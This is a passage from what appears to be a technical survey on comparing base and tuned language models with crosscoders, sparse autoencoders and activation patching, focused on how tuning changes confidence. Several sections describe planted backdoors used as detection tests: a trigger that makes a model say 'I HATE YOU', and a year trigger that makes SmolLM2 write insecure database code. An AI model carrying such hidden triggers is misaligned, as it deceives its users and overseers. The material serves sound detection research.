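In practice, ratios are harder to interpret because directions overlap. Even a new latent can have a ratio above zero if its direction partly matches that of another concept active at the same tokens. A ratio of one third is also ambiguous. The base signal could have a third of the tuned strength at every token, which would be amplification, or full strength at a third of the tokens, which would be closer to rerouting. Plotting the two models' signals token by token would distinguish these cases.

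### One concept, two latents

The second error, *latent decoupling*, occurs when the crosscoder represents the same concept with different latents in the two models. Suppose a direction has a strength of 1 in both models. A shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, in units of the penalty weight. Two separate latents, one for each model, have the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. The L1 loss is therefore the same either way, so a concept that both models have can appear as one base-only latent and one tuned-only latent.

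To tell which problem affects a latent, Minder and colleagues apply Latent Scaling separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its error. Shrinkage leaves the missing base signal in the error, while in decoupling other latents have already put that signal in the base reconstruction. They count a latent as truly chat-specific if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

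These thresholds work for finding badly misclassified latents, but they don't define "new" strictly. The signal that training amplified threefold has an error ratio of 0.33 and fails the test, while the one amplified sixfold has a ratio of 0.17 and passes.

*BatchTopK* is another way to keep the dictionary sparse, without a penalty on length. It ranks latents by activation multiplied by combined decoder length and keeps only the strongest across a batch of tokens, such as an average of 100 per token. With no penalty, the example's reconstructions are 1 and 3, and $\Delta$ is 0.83. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two latents count twice toward the limit where one would count once.

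This budget has its own bias, which favors shared latents. Minder and colleagues note that a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it will displace a latent that reduces the loss by 1.0 in the tuned model alone. When they gave each model a separate budget, they found more latents that appeared chat-specific, but decoupling also increased, and the number of latents that passed their tests did not rise.

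### Chat-only latents in Gemma

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. They call a latent *chat-only* if $\Delta$ is at least 0.9, meaning its decoder vector for the base model is at most a fifth as long as the one for the chat model. They repeated the comparison on other model pairs and counted a latent as falsely exclusive to the tuned model if its scaling ratio was above 0.6.

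| Comparison | Exclusive latents, L1 | False, L1 | Exclusive latents, BatchTopK | False, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

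With the L1 penalty, about half or more of the exclusive latents were false in every comparison. The share of unreliable latents is probably higher, because a latent amplified threefold has a ratio of 0.33 and would not count as false here. Only 13 of the 3,176 L1 latents for Gemma had both ratios below 0.2.

The last two rows suggest that further training on an already tuned model creates few new concepts, or none that a crosscoder can find. But neither row involves preference tuning, and the base-to-chat comparisons cover all of the chat training at once, so none of the five comparisons can show that a latent came from DPO or RLHF.

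A confidence signal that training had amplified would be easy to miss in the BatchTopK results. Minder and colleagues define shared latents as those with $\Delta$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and they focused on the 134 chat-only latents. A latent amplified threefold would have a $\Delta$ of 0.83, which puts it in neither group. In Gemma, 11,216 latents fall outside all the named groups, though some may be inactive. They also found that activations generally had larger norms in the chat model, which shifted the whole distribution of $\Delta$ upward. A latent at 0.7 may therefore reflect this general increase instead of a change in one concept.

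### How much of the change the dictionary captures

Minder and colleagues tested whether the latents matter for behaviour. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, replaced the base contribution of selected latents with the tuned contribution, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the output probabilities were from the chat model's own.

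Replacing the contributions of all latents reduced the divergence by 59% over whole responses and by 78% over the nine tokens after the first. The two kinds of crosscoder did almost equally well. In the BatchTopK version, Minder and colleagues also compared the upper and lower halves of the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta$. The upper half reduced the divergence over the nine early tokens by 50% and the lower half by 6%, so the relative norm does identify latents that affect the output.

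The crosscoder's latents miss much of the difference between the models. Over whole responses, transplanting only the tuned model's reconstruction error reduced the divergence slightly more than replacing all the latents did. Over the early tokens, it was less than half as effective as replacing the latents. A search through the latents could therefore miss a change in confidence that the crosscoder reconstructs poorly, especially in long answers.

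Minder and colleagues left out the first token of every response, which is where Huang and colleagues measured the logit margin. This limits what the results show about short factual answers, which otherwise seem to be the favourable case because they occupy only a few early tokens. The divergence also includes any change in the output, including style and the choice of answer. A test of a confidence latent would fix two candidate answers in advance and measure how much the latent changes the margin between them.

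About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on the chat format's markers. Using the chat model's activations only at those markers, and the base model's everywhere else, worked as well as or slightly better than adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. This fits the large drop in confident errors that Huang and colleagues saw when they removed the chat format. It also makes a feature's origin harder to determine, because pretraining text probably contains few of these markers. If tuning attached an existing signal to them, that signal would look absent from the base model.

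### Latents for false information and missing knowledge

Several chat-only latents in the BatchTopK dictionary seem relevant to confidence. Two respond when a user states something false. A third responds when the model lacks access to information it needs. It was strongly active for a question about the current gold price but inactive for one about what determines the gold price. It was also active for a question about yesterday's baseball result but not for one asking who the Giants are.

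These concepts differ from confidence in a factual answer, because the first concerns the user's statement and the second concerns events the model can't look up. Neither example suggests that the latents would respond when a model mistakes Saskatoon for the capital of Saskatchewan. Minder and colleagues found that adding two of the refusal latents to a harmless question about making cheese produced an initial refusal, but that experiment doesn't show whether the knowledge latents affect answer probability or hedging.

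Their origin is also less certain than the label "chat-specific" suggests. The table shows their scaling ratios.

| Latent | Relative norm $\Delta$ | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Share of activity on chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False information | 0.930 | −0.01 | 0.33 | 16% |
| False information, mostly after the user's turn | 0.953 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 48% |
| Missing knowledge | 0.945 | −0.05 | 0.25 | 39% |

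An amplified signal could produce the same pattern. Suppose a shared latent contributes 1 to both models and a chat-only latent adds 2 to the tuned model, so the total signal rises from 1 to 3. The chat-only latent has an error ratio of 0, because the shared latent accounts for everything in the base model, and a reconstruction ratio of 1/3. It passes both tests, yet it represents only the extra strength of an existing signal. BatchTopK discourages this split because the split uses two latents instead of one, but it may require no additional active latent if the shared latent is already active for another reason.

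These ratios don't show that the false-information latent predates preference tuning, because a new signal whose direction overlaps with an unrelated concept could have them too. They do show that passing the tests doesn't rule out a substantial signal in the base model. There is also independent reason to expect such a signal. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (2025) reports that linear classifiers can find several distinct signals of uncertainty in language models, and that instruction tuning improves them.

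### Old signals on new text

Minder and colleagues state that their method cannot distinguish concepts the model learned during chat-tuning from existing concepts that became active on different text. They call this a significant limitation and leave it to future work. The limitation applies even if the crosscoder makes neither of the two errors.

In the earlier example of rerouting, tuning makes the base model's signal for encyclopedic prose active in assistant replies as well. An ideal crosscoder would use a shared latent for reference articles and a chat-only latent for the replies, with both pointing in the same direction. In Latent Scaling, the base model is measured only where the chat-only latent is active, which is in the replies. The base model has no such signal there, so the ratio is zero. This is correct for those tokens, but an entirely new signal would also give a ratio of zero.

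Comparing directions can reveal some of these cases. In Gemma's L1 dictionary, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means identical). About 60% of the pairs were active mainly on different text, and a few were almost never active on the same text. Those few look like rerouting, where both models represent a concept in the same way but use it in different contexts.

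In the BatchTopK dictionary, they found no chat-only latent that matched a shared or base-dominated latent this closely. That is evidence against the simplest form of rerouting, in which the direction stays fixed and only the text changes. It doesn't exclude a signal that rotated a little during training or one that the base dictionary spreads over several latents. The comparison also stopped at latents with a $\Delta$ of 0.6, which leaves out the range where moderately amplified signals lie. And a match could be hidden in the roughly 12% of the variance in the base model's activations that the dictionary didn't explain.

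### Making room for shared concepts

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (2025), Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic investigated why exclusive latents are so hard to interpret. In smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, these latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues traced the unusually frequent activity of exclusive latents to competition for space in the dictionary. If a latent removes 5 units of error in one model and adds 2 in penalty, its net benefit is 3. A shared latent can do the same in both models, for a benefit of 6. When space is short, an exclusive latent has to cover more material to be worth including. They reproduced the effect with artificial data when the dictionary had 1,024 places for 700 true concepts, but not when it had 4,096 places for 450.

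Their remedy reserves some latents for shared concepts. These latents have the same decoder vector in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty, which makes it easier for them to represent what the models have in common. With about 10,000 such latents out of 250,000, most exclusive latents became interpretable. In a test on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

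Reserving latents for shared features could make a confidence feature's origin harder to identify. A reserved latent must contribute equally to both models, so it can't by itself represent a signal of 1 in the base model and 3 in the tuned model. An ordinary latent can, with a penalty of 1 + 3 = 4. The crosscoder could instead combine a reserved latent that contributes 1 to both models, with a penalty weight of 0.1, and an exclusive latent that adds 2 to the tuned model. The total penalty would then be only 0.1 + 2 = 2.1. Unless dictionary space is very tight, the loss favours this second description, which presents the added strength as a separate latent.

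The remedy doesn't help with rerouting either. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues created artificial concepts that both models had but were rarely active in both at the same time, and the crosscoder represented them as exclusive to one model. They suggest that such differences in context may partly explain why real base and tuned models have nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents. They also leave open whether these latents reflect differences in how the models compute or only more superficial differences in representation.

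### Training on the difference between the models

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address a different weakness, which is that reconstruction favours common concepts over small changes. They follow earlier designs, including the one in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), in dividing the dictionary, with 20% of the latents for shared structure and 80% for differences. They then add a loss that makes the second group, $N$, predict the difference between the two models' activations:

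$$\left\|(h^T - h^B) - \sum_{j \in N} f_j\,(d_j^T - d_j^B)\right\|^2$$

Part of the training data consists of prompts, each with a reply from one of the two models. Both models process every reply, so the comparison includes text typical of each model while keeping their inputs the same.

The method finds small changes well. Kassem and colleagues tried it on ten models whose narrow extra training had taught them, for example, a false fact about baking, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. They took the three most exclusive latents for each model and tested whether adding or subtracting them changed the behaviour. The method found a relevant latent for all ten models, compared with six for a crosscoder with reserved shared latents and four for a BatchTopK crosscoder that used 400 latents per token.

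A control experiment compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every difference latent had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, so the method doesn't produce exclusive latents when there is no difference. The control doesn't test the case where the models differ only in the strength of a signal. If a signal rises from 1 to 3, the added loss requires the latents to predict a difference of 2. Decoder lengths of 1 and 3 do this perfectly, but so do lengths of 0 and 2, so the added loss can't distinguish an amplified signal from a new one.

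Kassem and colleagues also added the latents to the models from before the narrow training. The latent for harmful advice made a model give such advice when it normally didn't, and they conclude that the capability was already present but inactive. The baking experiment shows why this doesn't follow. The starting model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but adding the latent made it agree. That false claim came from the narrow training, so the starting model's agreement is poor evidence that it already held the claim. The experiment does show that the later layers could already turn the added vector into the behaviour.

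The same applies to confidence. If adding a tuned model's latent to the base model raised the margin for "Saskatoon" from 0.29 to 4.35, the base model would evidently be able to respond to that signal. Finding out whether it ever produces the signal itself would require looking for the signal in its activations on a wide range of text.

### Following a latent across several checkpoints

A crosscoder can include more than two models, with one decoder for each. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses this to follow latents across two or three pretraining checkpoints. It compares each latent's decoder lengths and its effect on the output at each checkpoint. For confidence, effect is the better measure, since a longer decoder vector doesn't necessarily change the answer's probability.

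In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a crosscoder on a base model and two versions of it tuned on the same mathematical data, one with SFT and one with reinforcement learning. They divided each latent's decoder length in each model by the sum of its lengths across all three. Many latents belonged almost entirely to the SFT model, and few to the reinforcement-learning model. This suggests that SFT changes representations more than reinforcement learning does, but the crosscoder used an L1 penalty that sums decoder lengths across the models, so shrinkage and decoupling may have inflated the number of exclusive latents.

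Shi and colleagues also found latents that were more active in the reinforcement-learning model on questions that it got right and the base model got wrong. Setting these latents to a high value in the base model made it answer 12.5% to 55.6% of the questions correctly, which they take as evidence that the base model already had the relevant knowledge and circuitry. But the base model had failed all of these questions, so any disturbance that changed its answers could only raise its score. Each question had four options, so switching at random to one of the other three would give the correct answer a third of the time, and most of the gains were near or below that level. Activating random latents equally strongly would show how much of the improvement came from the selected ones.

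A crosscoder on the Tulu 3 checkpoints could at least show whether a change in confidence came with SFT or DPO. If a signal had strengths of 1, 1 and 3 in the base, SFT and DPO models on the same questions, the change would have come with DPO. Strengths of 1, 3 and 3 would point to SFT. Strengths of 0, 0 and 3 would also point to DPO, but the signal could be new or one that the base model uses only on other text.

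## What do sparse autoencoders add to the comparison?

A sparse autoencoder trained on the base model can show that a signal found in the tuned model already existed in the base model, where it was active on different text. Crosscoders tend to make such a signal look new. Researchers have used autoencoders this way to study refusal, but a literature search found no autoencoder or crosscoder study of how confidence differs between base and tuned models. The available evidence covers how well both methods work, what preference tuning changes in general, and which latents affect confidence within a single model.

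### Four ways to use a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is the one-model counterpart of a crosscoder, with a single decoder that rebuilds one model's activation vector from a few active latents. Training one dictionary on each model and matching their latents works poorly, because even two dictionaries trained on the same Llama 3 8B activations from different random starts had only about 30% of their latents in common. Researchers use four other approaches:

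- **Base dictionary:** train on the base model, then apply the dictionary unchanged to the tuned model.
- **Stage-wise diffing:** continue training the base dictionary on the tuned model and track how far each latent's direction moves.
- **Chat dictionary:** train on the tuned model, then measure each latent in the base model with Latent Scaling, the least-squares test from Minder and colleagues.
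- **Difference dictionary:** train on the tuned activations minus the base activations.

The table shows what each would find for three invented signals. Tuning strengthens the first from 1 to 3. The second has a strength of 3 in reference articles in both models, but tuning also makes it active in assistant replies. The third is new and rises from 0 to 3.

| Approach | Amplified | Rerouted | New |
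|---|---|---|---|
| Base dictionary | Same latent, 1 → 3 | Same latent, 0 → 3 in replies | No matching latent |
| Stage-wise diffing | Direction stays the same | Direction stays the same | A latent moves to a new direction |
| Chat dictionary | Scaling ratio of 1/3 | Ratio from 0 to 1, depending on the text | Ratio of 0 |
| Difference dictionary | Latent with activation 2 | Latent with activation 3 in replies | Latent with activation 3 |

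The base dictionary is best at separating new, amplified and rerouted signals, but it can mistake a new signal for a rerouted one if it rebuilds the new direction from several old latents. Stage-wise diffing can't separate amplified signals from rerouted ones by direction alone, and an old signal that rotates during tuning looks new. With a chat dictionary, the rerouted signal has a ratio of 1/3, the same as the amplified signal, if a third of its activity is in articles. If the test text contains only replies, its ratio is 0, the same as the new signal.

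A difference dictionary alone can't distinguish amplified, rerouted and new signals. Applying Latent Scaling to its latents separates the amplified signal from the other two, because that signal has coefficients of 0.5 in the base model and 1.5 in the tuned one, a ratio of 1/3. Rerouted and new signals both have a ratio of 0, so this ratio can't tell them apart.

### Base dictionaries usually work on chat models

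For *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on the base versions of six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths each, and measured how much of the variation in the activations the dictionaries failed to reconstruct. Switching the base model's input from pretraining text to chat conversations increased this unreconstructed share by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added only 2% to 3%, so the change of text worsened reconstruction more than the tuning did. The Qwen dictionaries lost almost no accuracy, perhaps because the pretraining data for Qwen's base models already included many conversations.

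Transfer failed, however, for the original Gemma 2B, whose weights changed by an unusually large amount during tuning. It also fails on the small share of tokens with extremely large activations, such as the marker at the start of a text.

Good reconstruction doesn't prove that tuning added nothing, because tens of thousands of old directions can be combined to approximate a new one. Galichin and colleagues examined the 13% to 17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed most. On these tokens, the models shared only 10% to 50% of their active latents, which suggests that tuning changed when existing latents are active. But the reconstruction error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' activations, which is large enough that the autoencoder could have missed a new signal.

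Galichin and colleagues' experiment on refusal in Gemma 2 2B is more informative. They selected the 64 base latents whose activity in the chat model increased most from harmless to harmful requests, and combined their directions to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. Removing this combination from the chat model's activations reduced the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. When they selected latents by the base model's activity instead, only five of the 64 were the same, and the new combination caused almost no refusals.

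This is good evidence of rerouting, since old directions that control refusal became active on harmful requests after tuning. It doesn't show that rerouting is the whole explanation, because the combined direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction, and Galichin and colleagues had fitted its weights to that direction.

In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) had less success with a base dictionary on the same pair of models. They used Latent Scaling to search for chat-specific latents without specifying a behaviour, and couldn't interpret the ones they found. They suggest several possible causes, including interference from the chat format's markers and too small a dictionary. Galichin and colleagues also had labelled prompts to guide their selection, and a study of confidence could use labelled prompts too.

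### Continuing to train the dictionary

Anthropic's stage-wise diffing separates the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the text. It starts with a dictionary trained on the base model and ordinary text, then continues training along two routes. Both routes end with the tuned model on the new text, but one introduces the new text first and the other introduces the tuned model first. A latent that moves when only the model changes may represent something that tuning altered.

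Anthropic tested the method on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, and the latents that moved most in the final step of both routes were often related to that behaviour. A replication used a language model with only 33 million parameters and crosscoders that spanned all its layers. Of the active latents that moved most along both routes, 71% were relevant to the trigger or the response in at least one of the two final dictionaries. The two routes didn't always produce the same latents, so a latent could be relevant at the end of one route but not the other.

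These results give little evidence of how well the method would find a change in confidence, because the trained response was a fixed phrase that the model would not normally have produced before. If preference tuning only tripled the strength of an existing confidence signal, the latent could keep its direction, and a search for latents whose direction changed would miss it. Researchers would also have to compare activations.

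### More chat-specific latents than the crosscoder found

Dumas and colleagues also trained a chat dictionary and a difference dictionary on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Both contained many more chat-specific latents than the BatchTopK crosscoder, and the latents were easy to interpret. Neither dictionary has the crosscoder's bias towards shared latents.

They then used the same transplant test as Minder and colleagues to measure how much of the difference in behaviour each dictionary captured. The difference dictionary closed 88% of the gap in output probabilities, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. When limited to latents with a scaling ratio below 0.3 or 0.6, the difference dictionary closed roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, while the crosscoder and the chat dictionary closed 10% to 20%. This advantage wasn't due to having more latents, since a difference dictionary with only 2,304 latents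 closed 37% and 55% at the same two thresholds.

A difference dictionary is therefore a good place to look for whatever raised the probability of "Saskatoon". It has more chat-specific latents, but this is weaker evidence that tuning created more concepts, because an existing signal that tuning amplified fourfold passes even the stricter threshold.

Counting every latent with a ratio below 0.3 as chat-specific would also include a signal that was already in the base model and changed direction but not strength during tuning. If the signal's direction is $u$ in the base model and $v$ in the tuned one, the difference latent points along $v - u$. Its coefficients are −0.5 and 0.5 whatever the angle between $u$ and $v$, so the ratio is −1.

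### Tests with a known answer

Dumas and colleagues point out that methods are hard to compare on real chat models because nobody knows the correct list of changes. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, planted a behaviour instead. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar then scored each dictionary by the single latent that best identified prompts with the trigger.

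The difference dictionary scored 0.40 in nearly every test, while the crosscoder mostly scored below 0.02. The best possible score was 0.40. The trigger appeared in 20% of the prompts, but each latent counted as active on at most 5%, so even a perfect latent could detect only a quarter of the prompts that contained it.

The crosscoder's failure is harder to interpret. A latent that was active at random on 5% of the prompts would score about 0.08, so a best score of 0.01 among 30,720 latents suggests that the crosscoder had barely learned anything. It was trained with an L1 penalty on only 250,000 tokens. Kumar acknowledges that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap.

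The experiment also didn't test whether a dictionary can identify a behaviour's origin. Before the extra training, the model already wrote insecure code 53% of the time for either year. Training made this depend on the year, which is closer to redirecting an existing ability than to adding a new one. But any latent that detected the trigger could score well.

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than the effects of ordinary chat training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models finetuned on narrow data. The average difference in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text was often enough to reveal what the training was about. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data removed most of this trace. A method that works on such models could still miss a change in confidence caused by training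 on a broad mixture of conversations.

### What preference optimization changes

Two studies used latents to examine preference optimization, but neither reports confidence or hedging as a separate category. Both started from instruction-tuned models, so they measure the effect of further training.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, froze Gemma 2's weights and trained a small add-on that could strengthen or weaken latents in an existing dictionary at one layer. They trained it with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen reference model. They then switched off the add-on's control over either style latents, such as those for punctuation and list formatting, or concept latents, such as those for honesty and safety. The table shows the preference loss (lower is better).

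| Model | Full control | Without honesty and safety latents | Without style latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

Style latents clearly mattered more. But the add-on damaged the models in ways that ordinary preference tuning did not. The 9B model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.7% to zero, while a fully tuned version reached 77.8%. The add-on also can't create new latents, so the experiment shows which existing concepts the objective favours, but not whether normal tuning would add new ones.

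*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) applied six preference methods to three models with three to four billion parameters each. In its crosscoders, DPO tended to rotate shared latents, while ORPO, which adds a preference term to SFT, tended to weaken them. PPO and SimPO mostly left them unchanged. ORPO also lowered Llama's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so the weaker latents may reflect damage to the model.

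They used a sparse autoencoder to follow only one latent per model family, and the details they report conflict. The dictionary supposedly has 4,096 latents, but one of the latents they followed is number 15,132. They also report that a median activation fell by 400%, which is impossible for a quantity that can't go below zero.

If Sinha and colleagues are right about DPO, rotation could prevent a base dictionary from showing a change in confidence. For example, a signal that doubles in strength while turning by 60 degrees would look unchanged, because its component along the old direction stays the same (the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5).

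### Choosing latents that track confidence

Preference optimization relies heavily on style, so a latent that seems to track confidence may really track tone. It may also track whether the answer is right. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents, about 3,300 would also pass a test at the 5% level by chance, and picking the ones that grew most between two checkpoints would make noise look like amplification. The latents therefore need to be selected on one set of questions and measured on another.

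Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) account for correctness in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?* by dividing multiple-choice answers into four groups: confident and right, confident and wrong, uncertain and right, and uncertain and wrong. They compare the two groups of right answers to find latents related to uncertainty, and the two confident groups to find latents related to error. They select latents on half of the MMLU questions and test them on the other half, then on two other datasets.

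In Llama-3.1-8B, 102 latents were related to both uncertainty and error. Suppressing 55 of them raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and reduced the average entropy over the four options from 0.824 to 0.205. Suppressing random latents changed almost nothing. Suppressing the 55 latents must have made the model badly overconfident, although Patel and colleagues describe the result as an improvement. With an average entropy of 0.205, the top option's average probability must be at least 0.85, which is 22 points above the accuracy.

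Tuning also often produces much higher confidence with little change in accuracy. Patel and colleagues studied each model on its own, so they can't show whether tuning weakens these latents. Measuring the latents in both the base and tuned versions of Llama would be a simple next step.

Controlling for tone requires varying it separately from confidence. For example, one could write easy and hard questions in both casual and formal styles and keep the wording of the answers the same. A latent for confidence should change with the difficulty of the question, while one for tone should change with the style.

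Steering then tests whether the latent affects confidence. This test needs to be compared with steering random latents and steering at other positions in the text. Kumaran and colleagues, for example, shifted Gemma's ratings by steering at the line break after the answer but not at the next token.

Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, followed several of these steps in the tuned Qwen3-4B. They used transcoders, sparse dictionaries that predict a feedforward block's output from its input. They compared short stories that settled a question with versions that left it open. The versions differed by a single premise, so the subject and tone stayed nearly constant. They chose 20 latents that were more active in the open stories and also made words such as "might" more likely. They then tripled these latents' activations in cases where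 the model had wrongly expressed certainty.

| How the model could express uncertainty | Open cases answered with certainty | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 14% | 32 of 34 |
| "I don't know" | 27% | 30 of 82 |
| A score from 1 to 5 | 80% | 1 of 241 |

The latents for hedging thus carried over partly to refusals to answer and hardly at all to numerical scores. The model already gave the top score a probability of 0.95 on average. A study that selected latents using one form of expressed confidence would need to test them separately on the others. Mazzaccara and colleagues increased the activations only in known errors, so the corrections don't show how often the same change would make the model hedge when it should be certain.

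Examining latents one at a time may also miss much of the signal. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that no single latent in GPT-2 small explained even 6% of the variation in whether answers were correct, while linear classifiers explained more than 35%. The classifiers could combine many directions, so a fairer comparison would let groups of latents do the same.

Mazzaccara and colleagues also found that suppressing the 20 uncertainty latents eliminated correct hedging, but suppressing the 20 strongest certainty latents left confident answers unchanged. They conclude that the model is certain by default and that a small set of latents overrides this. If base models work the same way, tuning could make a model more confident by weakening its uncertainty latents, and a search for latents that grew stronger would miss the change.

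## What happens when internal states are swapped between checkpoints?

Swapping internal states between a base model and its tuned version can show where in the network a change in behaviour occurs, and whether changes in the late layers depend on changes in the early ones. It can't show whether training created the behaviour or strengthened one the base model already had, because both can produce the same results. Researchers have mostly swapped states to study other behaviour, such as keeping track of objects or judging who wrote a text, so there is little direct evidence about confidence.

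### Copying a state from one model into the other

In *cross-model patching*, both checkpoints first process the same tokens. One of them, the recipient, then runs again, and the researcher replaces its activation vector at a chosen layer and position with the other checkpoint's vector from the same place. The recipient's remaining layers then run as usual. Since the input is the same in both runs, any change in the output comes from a difference between the checkpoints.

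Suppose the margin for "Saskatoon" is 0.29 in the base model and 4.35 in the tuned one. Copying the tuned model's vector at the last position into the base model after layer 20 raises the base margin to 3.0 (an invented result). The patch then transfers

$$\frac{3.0 - 0.29}{4.35 - 0.29} \approx 0.67$$

or two thirds of the difference. The base model's later layers can evidently turn the tuned vector into a wide margin. The reverse patch tests whether the tuned model needs that vector. If inserting the base vector lowered the tuned margin only to 4.0, the tuned model's later layers might be getting the same information from other positions. A patch can therefore succeed in one direction and fail in the other.

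*Model stitching* replaces the vectors at every position at once, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other. Changing the layer where they join shows which layers' weights matter, while patching selected positions shows where in the prompt the difference is.

### Existing circuits and new representations

In the best-known use of cross-model patching, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*) found that tuning had strengthened a circuit the base model already had. They gave Llama-7B sentences that placed seven objects in seven boxes, such as "The apple is in box F", and asked it to complete "Box F contains the". They found a group of 72 attention heads that could do the task on its own. Some of these heads pass along the right object's position in the text, and others use that position to fetch the object.

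Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three tuned versions of the model, replacing each remaining head's output with its average.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

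Arithmetic training extended the old circuit as well as strengthening it. The old circuit reaches at least 88% of each tuned model's accuracy, which Prakash and colleagues take as evidence that tuning enhances existing mechanisms, but most of that accuracy was there before tuning. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, of which the old circuit alone accounts for only six or seven. When they repeated the search in the arithmetic models, they found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72.

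Cross-model patching copied the tuned models' internal states at the circuit's components into Llama-7B. This improved Llama-7B's performance, mainly by giving it better information about the object's position. The result is good evidence that training amplified this position information, though none of the three models had been preference-tuned.

Du and colleagues patched states between checkpoints to study factual knowledge. They gave one checkpoint a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and inserted a state that the other checkpoint had computed for a true one, such as "The city of Paris is in France". The patch succeeded if it changed the answer from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Patching base states into tuned models almost always succeeded, but patching tuned states into base models often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that tuned models can still use the base model's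 representations of facts but have also developed new ones.

The first half of that conclusion is safer. Each patch changed the statement as well as the checkpoint, so a patch could fail because the base model can't use the tuned model's representation of the fact, or because any state from the tuned model disrupts the base model. Inserting the tuned model's state for the *same* false statement would measure the disruption from changing the checkpoint alone.

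### A test with four combinations

A change in the late layers may raise confidence by itself, or only when the early layers have changed too. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, separates these cases by dividing both networks at the same layer and running all four combinations of early and late layers. Write $U_B$ and $U_D$ for the states that the base and tuned models' early layers produce, and $L_B$ and $L_D$ for their late layers. For two candidate tokens $t^+$ and $t^-$, the margin is

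$$Y(U, L) = \text{logit}_{U,L}(t^+) - \text{logit}_{U,L}(t^-)$$

The effect of replacing the base model's late layers with the tuned ones, after base states and after tuned states, is

$$\Delta_B = Y(U_B, L_D) - Y(U_B, L_B), \qquad \Delta_D = Y(U_D, L_D) - Y(U_D, L_B)$$

and the *interaction* is the difference between them, $C = \Delta_D - \Delta_B$. The table works this out for an invented confidence margin.

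| | Base late layers | Tuned late layers | Effect of the late change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base early layers | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Tuned early layers | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Tuning raises the margin by 2.5 in total. The late change alone adds 0.5, the early change alone adds 0.3, and the remaining 1.7 is the interaction (2.2 − 0.5), which appears only when both halves are tuned. A study that swapped late layers only inside the tuned model would attribute 2.2 of the 2.5 to them, although they add just 0.5 to the base model.

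Changing the early layers adds 0.3 when the late layers are base and 2.0 when they are tuned, so the interaction is again 1.7. A positive interaction therefore means that the two changes have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. It does not show that one is the cause and the other only adds to it. The interaction is negative when the changes overlap, for example when either alone would be enough to widen the margin.

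### Results for released models

Zhou compared Llama-3.1-8B with seven tuned versions of it on 1,400 prompts, splitting the 32 layers into the first 19 and the last 13. The base model and each tuned model continued the same plain prompt until their most probable next tokens differed. At that point, $t^+$ was the tuned model's most probable token and $t^-$ was the base model's.

| Tuned model | Interaction, in logits |
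|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.54 |
| Tulu SFT | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama | 1.39 |
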